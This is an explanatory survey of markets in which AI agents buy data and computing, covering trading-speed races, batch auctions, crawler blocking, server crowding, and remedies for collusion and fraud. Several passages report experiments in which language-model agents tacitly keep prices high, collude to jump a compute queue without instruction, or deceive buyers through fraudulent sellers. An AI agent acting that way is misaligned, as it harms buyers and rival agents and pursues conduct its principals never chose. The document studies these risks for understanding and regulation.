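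Most exchanges process messages one at a time, so one firm comes first even if all are equally fast. If ten equally fast firms react to the same news, one is the market maker trying to cancel its outdated quote, and the other nine are trying to snipe it by trading at the old price first. The market maker loses this race 90% of the time.

Ordinary investors pay for this race, as a simple example shows. Suppose news moves a share's value by 10 cents once a minute, and nine ordinary investors a minute each trade one share. The market maker charges each of them *h* cents, and a sniper that wins the race earns 10 − *h*. Firms can choose either role, so both must be equally profitable, which requires 9*h* = 10 − *h*, or *h* = 1 cent. The investors therefore pay 9 cents a minute in total, the same amount the race is worth to the firms.

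Ten equally fast firms each earn an average of 0.9 cents a minute. A firm that bought a faster connection could win every race and earn 9 cents, so it would pay up to 8.1 cents a minute for one. Once the other nine have bought the same connection, each firm earns 0.9 cents again, minus the cost of the connection. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma and that investors pay for it through the spread.

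The race doesn't reduce the prize in this example, since the news still moves the price by 10 cents. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) found the same pattern in market data. Competition hadn't made the opportunities smaller or rarer, but firms had to be faster and faster to profit from them.

### What the race costs investors

Ordinary market records don't include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show who won a race but not who lost it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained records of these failed attempts from the London Stock Exchange. They studied nine weeks of trading in shares of the 350 largest British companies in autumn 2015.

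A typical share among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner usually beat the fastest loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about 22% of trading volume, but the average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money within a second. Six firms accounted for 82% of wins and 87% of losses, because they kept racing each other.

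The races cost investors about half a cent for every $100 traded outside them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, and that the prizes in stock markets worldwide total about $5 billion a year. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange, and it measures the prize rather than what firms spend to win it. If the simple contest model applied to six equal firms, they would spend five sixths of the prize, but nobody knows whether their real costs are that high.

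Such races are hard to measure elsewhere. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines public data from the futures exchange CME and finds orders that arrive millionths of a second apart. Races are the leading explanation, but the data can't confirm it because the public feed omits failed attempts. The x402 ledger similarly records which agents paid for data, but not whether they were too late to profit from it.

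### Holding auctions at short intervals

Cramton and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange collects orders during the interval, adds up supply and demand at the end, and carries out all trades at a single price. A market maker that sees news during the interval can usually cancel its old price before the auction. If several firms want the same share, the firm that offers the best price gets it, even if another firm's order arrived first.

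A small speed advantage then rarely matters. If one firm is 10 millionths of a second faster than another, it can use that lead only when news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction. With auctions every tenth of a second, and news equally likely at any moment, this happens once in 10,000 news events.

The Taiwan Stock Exchange provided a test in reverse in March 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares 100 large Taiwanese shares with shares in South Korea. After the switch, market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, and overall trading costs rose, mostly in frequently traded shares. In less active shares, other costs fell enough to offset the market makers' extra losses.

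Trading volume also rose, probably because sniping generates trades. Exchanges earn money from volume, so they may prefer continuous trading even if it costs investors more. The effect on how accurately prices reflected information was mixed.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) examines the same switch and reports narrower spreads, more trading and more stable prices. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong instead of South Korea. Citadel Securities is a market maker with a stake in the outcome, but the disagreement also shows that the Taiwanese evidence is hard to interpret. The switch coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the results depend heavily on which market serves as the comparison. Even a clear result might not apply to the proposed auctions every tenth of a second, because Taiwan's were fifty times less frequent.

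There is also a theoretical objection. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) shows that auctions can cost investors more when some traders have private information. In its example, a seller offers two shares without knowing whether one or two buy orders will arrive. Each buy order suggests that a share is worth $1 more, making it worth $1 if one order arrives and $2 if two do. All buyers pay the highest price needed to fill the orders.

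The seller could break even by asking $1 for the first share and $2 for the second, but it earns more by asking $1.50 for the first. If one order arrives, it makes 50 cents, and if two arrive, the second share sets the price at $2 anyway. A competitor that offered a share at $1.20 would gain 20 cents if one order arrived. If two arrived, it would have to sell a share worth $2 for $1.50, so it would lose money on average. Competition therefore doesn't remove the extra charge. Eibelshäuser and Smetak suggest letting traders make their prices depend on how many orders arrive, which removes the extra charge in their model.

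The best interval between auctions is uncertain too. Less frequent auctions leave traders waiting and unsure whether their orders will succeed, and may bring more privately informed traders into each auction. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite two estimates that favour roughly two auctions a second. But a faster market isn't always worse for investors. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) reviews research which finds that a faster exchange widens spreads only when news is frequent compared with ordinary investors' orders.

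Exchanges have another reason to resist periodic auctions, because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers close to their own. This is a real data market in which the seller profits from its customers' race. Periodic auctions made up only about 1.5% of European trading volume in January 2019. A seller of data to AI agents could also weaken a race by releasing updates to all its customers at fixed times, but it would then gain less from selling a faster feed.

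### A race to understand other agents

Agents can also compete on how well they interpret data and predict each other. Vincent Glode, Richard Green and Richard Lowery modeled this kind of competition between financial firms in a 2012 article, *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race*. In their model, a firm that is good at valuing assets is harder to exploit in negotiations, so its rivals invest in expertise too. These investments cancel out in normal times, but they can make things worse when markets become volatile, because firms refuse to trade with counterparts that may know more than they do.

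Vidal and Durfee (1998), in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, simulated a related race with five buyers and eight sellers of information. In each of 10,000 auctions, a buyer asked for bids, chose one and then discovered the quality of what it had bought. Each seller's quality was fixed, and better quality cost more to produce. The agents had three levels of sophistication:

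- Level-0 agents learn which prices have paid off for them, and don't consider other agents at all.
- Level-1 agents also keep records of what others do. A seller predicts its rivals' bids, and a buyer remembers the quality each seller delivered.
- Level-2 sellers assume that the other agents are level 1, work out what they will do and choose the best response.

When buyers were level 0, a single level-1 seller usually beat its level-0 rivals, and its advantage was larger when prices changed more often. It learned faster because it could watch what other agents did instead of waiting to see how its own prices performed. When all sellers offered the same quality, prices settled and the advantage disappeared.

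Part of the level-1 seller's profit came from deceiving buyers. Level-0 buyers judged an offer only by its price, so a seller of poor information could charge as much as a seller of good information. Level-1 buyers prevented this deception by returning to sellers that had delivered good quality. With these buyers, the level-1 seller earned less than a similar level-0 seller, because it wrongly treated them as naive and charged them too much.

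The advantage also shrank when more sellers became level 1. When there were more than four level-1 sellers, a remaining level-0 seller earned more than a similar level-1 seller. A race in modelling ability may therefore stop by itself once enough competitors have joined it, whereas each agent should buy the $3 dataset whatever its rival does.

A level-2 seller facing level-1 agents won an overwhelming share of the auctions, even against some sellers with slightly better quality. But Vidal and Durfee gave it perfect models of the other agents, which real sellers would have to learn from limited data. Such models also take much more computation to run. Even a complete level-1 model would be impractical. With 20 possible prices, eight sellers and five buyers, a seller would have to track about 128 billion combinations of buyer and bids. Vidal and Durfee used a simpler approximation.

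Some of this effort produces a net benefit. Buyers who learn which sellers are reliable get better information and give sellers a reason to provide it, whereas sellers who improve their predictions mostly take sales from each other or money from buyers.

Experiments with language models have had mixed results on whether a stronger model gets better deals. In the simulated markets of Bansal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation much better than GPT-4o, so a more capable model can protect its principal. But in the pricing experiments of Bichler and colleagues, a simple learning method earned more than a language model by undercutting its predictable prices, a strategy that doesn't require a large model.

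The size of a purchase limits how far this race can go. If a better model gets prices that are 10% lower but costs one cent more to run per purchase, it saves money only on purchases above 10 cents. Most x402 payments are 10 cents or less. Agents that buy single pages therefore have little reason to keep upgrading the models they negotiate with, while agents that negotiate large data contracts have much more.

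### Crawlers and the sites that block them

Websites and the programs that copy them have been in an arms race for more than 25 years. *Spiders and Crawlers and Bots, Oh My* (2001) describes its early stages. Shopping robots collected online shops' prices so that customers could compare them. Some shops objected because the robots threatened their profits, took visitors away from their advertisements and used their computers' capacity.

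A site could post a file asking robots to stay away, but robots could ignore it. It could also block suspicious visitors or require a password, though these measures could get in the way of real customers. No method reliably kept robots out while leaving a site open to the public. The article warned of a "technological arms race" in which better robots would lead sites to add restrictions that made them worse for ordinary visitors.

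Some companies went to court instead. eBay sued Bidder's Edge, whose robots collected auction listings, and Register.com sued Verio, whose robots collected customers' contact details. Both courts treated the robots' visits as a form of trespass. The robots accounted for at most 1.53% of queries to eBay and 2.3% of those to Register.com, but the courts reasoned that the harm could become serious if many other companies sent robots too. Critics considered this reasoning speculative. The courts also suggested that sites could restrict robots through contracts with their users.

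*Spiders and Crawlers and Bots, Oh My* supports such contracts, partly because of the IBM group's simulations of price wars. It predicted that sellers would check each other's prices so often that their robots would outnumber shoppers' robots. It also predicted that sites and robots might then start charging each other for information, and 25 years later sites have begun to charge.

More is at stake now because AI companies' crawlers collect whole articles, not just prices. Akamai argues that sites should charge these crawlers instead of blocking them, since a publisher that blocks them disappears from AI systems' answers. Akamai sells services to such sites, but the contest model supports part of its argument.

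Suppose access to a site is worth $10 a day to a crawler's owner and costs the site $10 a day in lost visitors. The site spends money on blocking the crawler, the owner spends money on getting in, and the crawler's chance of success equals its owner's share of the total spending. Each side then spends $2.50 a day, and the crawler gets in half the time. On average, its owner gains $2.50 a day and the site loses $7.50. If the owner instead paid the site between $2.50 and $7.50 a day for open access, both would be better off, because together they would save the $5 a day they spend on blocking and getting in.

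A crawler's owner will pay a site only if the site can block crawlers that don't pay. A site would lose its bargaining power if it stopped blocking, and could ask for more if it got better at it. Payment can reduce the effort spent on blocking and evasion, but both sides still have a reason to invest in them in case negotiations fail. Cloudflare's pay per crawl relies on both blocking and payment.

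There is little evidence so far that payment has eased the race. The payment systems are new, and AI agents still spend very little through x402. Payment records also omit crawlers that got in without paying and sites that nobody tried to copy, so even a large rise in payments wouldn't prove that sites and crawler operators were spending less on fighting each other.

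## What changes when agents buy computing power?

A data seller can make enough copies to serve every customer. A seller of computing power can add machines later, but in the short run it has a fixed number of processors, so it can't take the whole market by undercutting its rivals.

### How limited capacity changes prices

Suppose 1,000 agents each want to run one job an hour, and the most each will pay per job varies, spread evenly from zero to 10 cents. At a price of *p* cents, 1,000 − 100*p* of them buy. Two sellers, A and B, offer identical computing time, and an extra job costs them nothing to run. If each had enough capacity to serve every buyer, they would undercut each other until the price was close to zero.

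Now suppose each seller can run only 300 jobs an hour. At 4 cents, exactly 600 agents want to buy, so both sellers are full and neither can sell more by cutting its price. If the agents that value a job most are served first, a seller that alone raises its price to *p* cents sells 700 − 100*p* jobs and earns less than before. The competitive benchmark is therefore 4 cents, and each seller earns $12 an hour without colluding.

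If another 1,000 agents with the same range of values arrive, the price rises to 7 cents. The sellers still run 600 jobs, but competition is now among the buyers rather than the sellers, and agents that value a job at between 4 and 7 cents lose their places to newcomers.

A and B could still collude by leaving machines idle. In the original market, if each ran only 250 jobs, the price would be 5 cents and each would earn $12.50. But a seller that cheated could fill all 300 places at just under 5 cents and earn nearly $15. By the formula for price collusion, the discount factor would have to be at least (15 − 12.50)/(15 − 12), or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for two sellers with unlimited capacity. Because capacity is scarce, each seller already earns $12 under competition, so collusion adds little and retaliation is milder. A high price for computing is therefore weak evidence of collusion, though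 it would be more suspicious if machines stood idle while the price was high.

### Programs that pay for processor time

People traded computer time before programs did. In 1968, Ivan Sutherland described a market in which users bid by hand for blocks of time on a single shared computer. Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed in *Markets and Computation* that programs should do the trading. They argued that prices could coordinate the local decisions of many separate parties so that the whole system works well. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), redesigned processor scheduling as an auction in which a waiting program's bid rises steadily until it wins.

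Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992), in *Spawn*, built a working market of this kind at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It sold time on office workstations that nobody was using:

1. An auction program on each idle machine offers the next slice of time, typically 60 seconds.
2. Buyers' programs send sealed bids.
3. Just before the current slice ends, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A lone bidder pays nothing.
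4. The winner has the machine to itself, and can keep it for further slices as long as it pays the market price.
5. A large task can split into smaller ones, which share its money and bid for other machines. The task spreads to more machines when prices are low and shrinks when they rise.

On up to nine machines, Spawn achieved about 90% of the speed the same machines could have reached without it. In a test with six machines, three tasks together received 6 cents per second in the system's own currency. If they spent it all, the price should have averaged 1 cent per machine per second. The measured average was 0.98 cents, with fluctuations of about 13%.

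In another test, two tasks were competing for six machines when a third arrived with as much money as the other two combined. Within a few auctions, the price doubled from 0.33 to 0.67 cents per second. Tasks also received computing time roughly in proportion to their funds. In a simulation of 64 machines, three tasks with funds in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1.

In Spawn, a buyer's share of the machines was close to its share of total spending, as in the contest model. If every buyer doubled its budget, each would therefore pay twice as much for the same computing. But Spawn doesn't show that buyers would enter such an arms race, because the experimenters fixed the budgets and the currency was worthless outside the system.

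Prices were less steady when only one machine was for sale. In simulated auctions, three bidders received $1, $2 and $3 per round and saved whatever they didn't spend. The price averaged $6 but kept moving between $3 and $8. Waldspurger and colleagues therefore suggested dropping the auction and dividing the machine's time in proportion to each buyer's funds.

Each subtask in Spawn bid all the money it had, so the bidders needed no judgement. Most of the language model traders that Struski and colleagues tested had more freedom and ended further from the competitive price, so a more capable bidder doesn't guarantee a steadier market.

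### Why old information makes demand swing

Agents often share computers without prices, and each picks the machine that seems least busy. Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart, who worked on Spawn, called such systems computational ecosystems and studied them from the late 1980s. Kephart later worked on the IBM group's models of price wars. The ecosystem models produce similar cycles, but among buyers.

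Suppose 100 agents share two equally fast servers, with 60 on A and 40 on B. Each round, ten agents move to whichever server the latest report shows as less busy. If the report is current, ten agents leave A, each server has 50, and nobody moves again. If the report is two rounds old, agents keep leaving A for two more rounds after the servers are level, because the report still shows 60 agents there. The number on A falls to 30, then climbs to 70, and keeps swinging between the two in a ten-round cycle.

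Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, describe the general model. A share *f* of the agents uses the first of two resources, and what each resource pays depends on how many agents use it. Agents reconsider their choice at random moments, at an average rate *α*, and *f* then changes at the rate

*α* × (*ρ* − *f*),

where *ρ* is the probability that an agent prefers the first resource when it reconsiders. Agents also misjudge the payoffs by random amounts. With accurate and current information, *f* settles where both resources pay the same. If *ρ* depends on what *f* was some time ago, *f* can oscillate regularly or move chaotically, so that it never settles or repeats.

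The problem is how strongly agents react to outdated information, not an inability to learn. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a different kind of system, in which penalties arrive late.

### How a mixed population steadies demand

Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, proposed a remedy that needs no central controller. Agents choose among several strategies, and the successful ones spread. In the version that Youssefmir and Huberman describe, if the agents using a strategy make up 10% of all agents but earn 15% of the total payoff, then 15% of the agents that reconsider their strategy choose that one.

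In the example with two servers, an agent might use the report from ten rounds ago. Because the cycle takes ten rounds, that report matches the current loads exactly. The agent does better than those using the two-round-old report, so others copy it. Fewer agents then move together, and the swings shrink. But if everyone used the ten-round-old report, demand would start to swing again in a slower cycle, so each strategy works best when most agents are using others.

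Youssefmir and Huberman show a case with 100 strategies, which differ only in how old their information is. At first, 99% of the agents use the newest information available and demand moves chaotically. After more swings, the agents spread out over many strategies and demand settles.

This is a form of niche separation among buyers. In the case above, agents share the same machines but respond to changes at different times. In a second version, each strategy is a preference for one of the two resources, so the agents partly divide the resources among them. The agents don't have to agree to this or threaten retaliation, because an agent that does what most others do gets worse service.

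Demand doesn't stay steady forever, though. When it is steady, all the strategies earn the same reward, so agents have no reason to prefer one over another and the mix of strategies drifts at random. Occasionally, too many agents end up with similar strategies and demand becomes unstable. Rewards then differ again, which pushes the agents back towards a stable mix. In simulations with 2,000 agents and three strategies, these bursts of instability were more frequent but shorter when agents changed strategy more often.

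All of this comes from mathematics and simulation, and the agents pay nothing. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) suggests a different remedy for swings caused by late reports, deliberately giving some agents false information. That would be hard to defend in a market where the agents are paying customers.

### Buying inference in 2026

Most agents buy model inference rather than renting processors by the minute. Inference is already the largest category of AI agents' spending in FintecDaily's account of x402. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that agents need so much of it because they work in loops of reasoning, tool use and self-correction, and each loop consumes more tokens.

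Inference combines computing power, which is scarce, with a model, which may be easy to copy. Any firm with suitable machines can run an openly available model, so sellers of the same open model should undercut each other while they have spare capacity. The owner of a closed model can charge more even when its machines are idle. A high price for inference could therefore be due to a shortage of computing power, a better model or collusion.

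The x402 payment records give only a hint of how concentrated the sellers are. Hodge traced much of the money to a single contract or router, but a router can pass money on to many model providers, so the records don't show how many firms supply the computing. They also leave out the inference agents buy through ordinary accounts.

If a seller posts a fixed price and its machines are full, agents face delays and refusals instead of a higher price. They then have to guess which seller has room.

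### Language model agents that crowd onto one server

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested how well language models make this guess. Each of 16 agents had one job to finish on either of two simulated servers. Server A could run six jobs per round, and server B could run two.

GPT-6-Luna agents that could see the previous round's request counts behaved much like the agents in the old models. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A turned away moved to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

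In a second test, A had broken down and recovered, but the official report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had one round left to finish their jobs. Ezaki and colleagues showed them a record of a successful request to A. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent then chose A, so six jobs finished while B sat idle. Seven requests to A and two to B would have finished eight. With the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, too many agents chose B.

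The agents tended to make the same choice because they ran on the same model and read the same prompt. They weren't copying each other, since they all chose at the same moment. If each had independently chosen A with 74% probability, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt, without explaining what it was for. The table gives the average number of jobs finished, out of a possible eight:

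| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

With the first two models, a meaningless difference between agents was enough to spread them over both servers. This supports Hogg and Huberman's idea that buyers who differ use shared resources better. However, the experimenters supplied the differences in this experiment, and the agents had no time to learn which choices worked best. Crowding did no harm when server A had room for everyone.

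Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seems to find the opposite. Seven agents built on very small language models repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them. If too many tried, all of them failed. When the resource could serve fewer than half of the agents, groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than a baseline group of identical agents. When it could serve more than half, they almost never overloaded it.

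But Johnson calculated the baseline by assuming that each agent tries with exactly the right probability, for instance 2/7 when there is room for two. Real agents, including identical models, would have to find that probability. Among the groups that learned, the one with identical models did worst under scarcity, which fits Hogg and Huberman's theory. This is probably because similar agents all try at once, and a group of three can't fit into two places.

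### Paying for a place in the queue

Buyers of computing can also collude. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language model agents competed for a limited supply of cheap processor hours, and an agent could pay a fee to guarantee its place in the queue. Two agents sometimes moved each other ahead and delayed the rest, without being instructed to. Other agents then had to use slower or more expensive computing, and some jobs remained unfinished. Warnings to behave fairly often failed to prevent this.

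The same fee could lead to an arms race. If every agent pays to move ahead, the queue stays in the same order and they all have less money. But the experimenters set the fee, so agents couldn't outbid each other as they could in a real auction.

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents with different inference costs choose their bids with the help of learning algorithms, but they bid for the right to carry out the next step of a task, not for processors. When only one agent can take that step, it has no competing buyers and bids as little as possible, so the agents that did the earlier steps may not earn enough to cover their own inference costs.

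None of these experiments lets language model agents decide how much to spend outbidding each other for processors, and none includes competing sellers of computing power that set their own prices. For now, the argument that buyers would enter an arms race is based on the contest model and Spawn's fixed budgets, and the reasons to think sellers would not find it easy to collude are theoretical.

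## What harm could these markets do, and what can be done about it?

High prices, abandoned topics, arms races and crowded servers hurt different people, and the evidence is much better for some of these harms than for others:

| Harm | Who bears it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | Principals whose agents buy | Theory, simulations with AI agents, a field study of petrol stations |
| Topics that no seller serves | Buyers with unusual needs | Theory, simulations with simple programs |
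| Wasted spending | Rival buyers, sometimes their customers | Field measurements in share trading, only theory for data |
| Data in few hands | Small sellers at first, later buyers too | Mostly theory, some concentration on Ocean Protocol |
| Instability when agents react alike | Sellers that fail, buyers who lose their supplier | Simulations with AI agents |
| Conduct that no principal chose | Anyone it hurts, and principals who must answer for it | Simulations with AI agents |

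So far, the sums are small. Hodge estimates that AI agents spend at most about $11,000 a month through x402. If every seller charged 5 cents when competition would bring the price to 3.33 cents, a third of that money, or less than $4,000 a month, would be overpayment.

Concentration could become a larger problem as the market grows. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect the agent industry to become about as concentrated as the model industry if firms need their own large AI models to offer successful agents. A few providers' agents would then buy most of the data and could push down what publishers earn.

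The last harm in the table is the hardest to blame on anyone. Two principals may each tell their own agent to maximise long-run profit, and the agents may then keep prices high together, although neither principal asked for this.

### How price cuts can end in monopoly

Low prices can also do harm if they drive sellers out of the market. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated five firms that sold the same product to about 30 customers a day for a year. Each unit cost the firms $1. A firm started with $500, paid $2 a day in overheads and left for good if it ran out of cash. Customers compared a limited number of firms and bought from the cheapest.

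When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms that used Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, and the survivors charged 3.42 times the unit cost. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt and prices ended at 3.69 times cost. Firms that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and charged 1.94 times cost. These averages come from three runs per model.

The rules made bankruptcy likely. Firms also paid a daily tax of 5% on their cash, so a firm that sold at cost would use up its $500 in about 51 days. Without the tax, it would last 250 days. New firms couldn't enter, although a price of more than three times cost would normally attract them. The bankruptcy rates are therefore a poor guide to real markets, but the differences between models are still informative because all three faced the same rules.

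### Why testing one agent isn't enough

Suppose a pricing agent charges whatever its rival charged the day before. A tester pairs it with a seller that always charges the competitive price of 3.33 cents, and the agent charges 3.33 cents too. But two copies of this agent that both open at 5 cents will keep charging 5 cents. The tester would not learn this by testing the agent only against that one seller.

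*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, like the 16 agents that crowded onto one server. In conflict, agents with opposed goals make each other worse off, as in an arms race. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list seven risk factors from this work, including network effects, unequal information and selection pressures, none of which a tester can observe in an agent on its own.

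Newer experiments support this view. Magistrali (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, added a few agents that always argued for the same decision to a group that was judging alerts. The group reached very different decisions on some alerts that a lone agent judged almost identically. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), changing only the order in which small Llama 3B agents acted shifted their approval rate by up to 59 percentage points.

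*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that single-agent tests can't predict collusion or cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads through the others. But tests of groups can make useful predictions. Magistrali could forecast how strongly a stubborn minority would influence a group by observing the group without one, including in groups of 24 and 48 agents.

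*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting all the agents in a closed copy of their intended setting and letting them interact for many rounds. Testing every possible group this way takes a lot of computing time. If each of five sellers can run on any of ten models, there are 2,002 possible combinations, even when every seller uses the same prompt. One run of 1,000 rounds took Keppo and colleagues 48 to 72 hours, so running each combination once would take at least 11 years of computing time. Testers can spread the work over many machines, but they will still have to decide which groups matter most.

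### More sellers and more varied models

When there are more sellers, they must give more weight to future profit to keep colluding, and differences between them can make collusion harder to sustain. Keppo and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators encourage new sellers and a variety of pricing methods. They also suggest that merger reviewers consider whether a merger would give pricing agents the same objectives, such as the same weight on future profit.

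The evidence comes from their simulations and is mixed. Some differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size had little effect.

Having more sellers also means more duplicated work. If collecting a dataset costs $20 a day, ten sellers who each collect the same data spend $200 a day in total. And if prices fall close to the cost of making a copy, most of the sellers will eventually leave the market.

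Variety can also widen the gap between strong and weak agents. In two of the mixed markets that Bichler and colleagues studied, one type of agent took at least about two thirds of the profit. Buyers with weaker models are also easier to manipulate. Mixing large and small versions of the same model could therefore widen the gap without lowering prices, so regulators who want variety should look for agents with different learning methods or objectives.

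### Hiding prices from rivals but not from buyers

Collusion is harder to sustain when sellers can't see their rivals' prices, because they can't retaliate against a price cut they don't see. Even a delay before rivals notice a cut makes collusion harder. In both Keppo's and Bichler's simulations, agents with less information about their rivals charged lower prices.

Under x402, sellers quote the same price to buyers and to rivals' programs. If sellers stop publishing prices to hide them from rivals, buyers can't easily compare offers, and sellers can charge more without colluding. One solution is sealed bids. A buyer's agent announces what it needs, sellers reply privately, and the agent compares the replies. The buyer has to wait for the replies, and a rival can still pose as a buyer to learn prices. A small fee per quote would make this spying more expensive.

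The UK cement market offers a precedent for limiting coordination between sellers. In 2014, the Competition Commission found that producers were coordinating their behaviour. Its remedies included a ban on general letters announcing price rises, so producers had to write to each customer about that customer's own prices.

Letting buyers compare more offers can harm sellers. In *Agent Bazaar*, when customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of the firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had instructions not to sell below cost. Karten and colleagues suggest that firms cut prices more aggressively when they see more of their rivals' prices, but what the experiment varied was how many firms each customer compared.

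Some data reveals information about both competitors and customers. Keppo and colleagues point out that rent records show what competitors charge and what tenants are willing to pay. They cite research showing that limiting competing firms' access to data about customers can harm those customers. A rule against sharing therefore needs to specify which data it covers.

### Telling agents not to collude

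Telling agents to avoid collusion can lower prices substantially. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, prices ended just above cost in three of four pairings. In the fourth, where one agent had less data, the price fell only to 1.44, slightly below the competitive level of 1.47.

A data seller can't sustain a price just above cost. In the experiment, the product costs 1.00 to supply, and under the demand formula two sellers that charge 1.04 earn only about a tenth of the competitive profit, which would leave them little to pay for collecting data. Firms also have no financial reason to include the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could currently check whether they did.

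### Training agents to keep a market stable

Karten and colleagues tried to prevent bankruptcies with a "Stabilizing Firm", an agent prompted to charge more than its costs and never follow competitors' price cuts. This worked well when each customer saw only one firm. When each customer saw three firms, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still failed, even with three stabilising firms in the market.

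The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for good results in simulated markets. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87% during training. Even among untrained competitors, survival rose from 0% to 68%, because the trained firms no longer joined the undercutting.

The price settled near $2.00. If five firms split 30 customers a day evenly, overheads add about 33 cents to the cost of each unit, so a firm breaks even at about $1.33 before tax. The training therefore kept firms in business at a price about 50% above break-even. This isn't tacit collusion, because a trained firm doesn't retaliate, but competing sellers who agreed to install such an agent would be fixing a minimum price.

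The researchers' measure of success, the Economic Alignment Score, doesn't account for this problem. It combines stability, resistance to fraud, profit and "welfare", which here means the share of the market that survives, not what buyers gain. A cartel with no bankruptcies, steady prices and high profits would do very well on every part except resistance to fraud, which its prices don't affect. A measure used to train agents for good market behaviour should include what buyers pay. The trained agents also faced copies of one fixed model, so they might do worse against rivals that adapt.

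### Reputation and payment rules

Buyers who can't judge data before they pay need another reason to trust a seller. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, tested a reputation system in Diagon, a simulated market in which 25 agents from five model families hire one another for tasks such as programming and querying data. A purchase works as follows:

1. An agent posts a task, and others send sealed bids with a price and a plan.
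2. The buyer chooses a bid, and the winner does the work.
3. The buyer inspects the result and pays between 50% and 100% of the bid.
4. The percentage goes on both agents' records, which everyone can see.

Liu and colleagues count a transaction as disputed when the buyer pays less than 95% of the bid. In three runs of 24 rounds, buyers disputed about 42% of 1,957 transactions. Many of these disputes were justified, because about 41% of the work scored below half marks. But buyers also disputed 14% of adequate work, and the dispute rate didn't fall as agents built up records.

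The minimum payment protects workers from buyers who refuse to pay, but workers still earned an average of 59% of the bid for work that scored zero. A data market with the same rule would attract sellers of worthless data that costs nothing to produce.

Agents in the market ended up with 3.2 times the wealth of agents that did all their own tasks, but the study's profit formulas favour the market. An agent that hires another agent collects the full reward even if the work fails, while a self-sufficient agent earns a reward in proportion to its score, which averaged 46%. The link between good reputations and wealth is also partly automatic, because an agent's reputation is the share of its bids that buyers paid.

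Other rule changes had unexpected effects. Instructions to be honest led to more disputes, because honest buyers were less willing to pay for poor work. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, the share of trades between families fell from 86% to 67%. Random matching would give 83%, so agents started to favour their own family. A regulator that wants a variety of models in the market may therefore need to know who uses which model but keep that information private. Each of these results comes from a single run.

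The designers of a reputation system must also decide how far to trust newcomers. In Diagon, new sellers start with no record, which makes it harder for them to compete. In the second market of *Agent Bazaar*, where 12 agents sell used cars to 12 others, new sellers start with a good reputation of 0.8 out of 1. One fraudster controls several sellers and replaces any whose reputation falls below 0.3. Fraudulent sellers earned less than 5% of revenue when the fraudster controlled three of the 12 sellers, and 10% to 17% when it controlled nine. Opening a new wallet costs almost nothing, so data sellers could use the same trick.

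When fraudsters controlled half the sellers, a prompt that told buyers to check prices against claims and reputations cut the fraudsters' share by about 30%. Training a buyer raised its detection rate only from 88% to 92%. The trained buyer was also cautious, buying just 17% to 33% of honest offers, so preventing fraud also loses honest sellers some sales.

Under escrow, a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the goods or someone settles any dispute. Diagon didn't test escrow. It would help most with large purchases, because having a model check a one-cent article could cost another cent. A marketplace could instead check a random sample of goods and ban sellers that fail, but a ban works only if sellers can't easily return under a new name.

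### Spending limits, logs and certification

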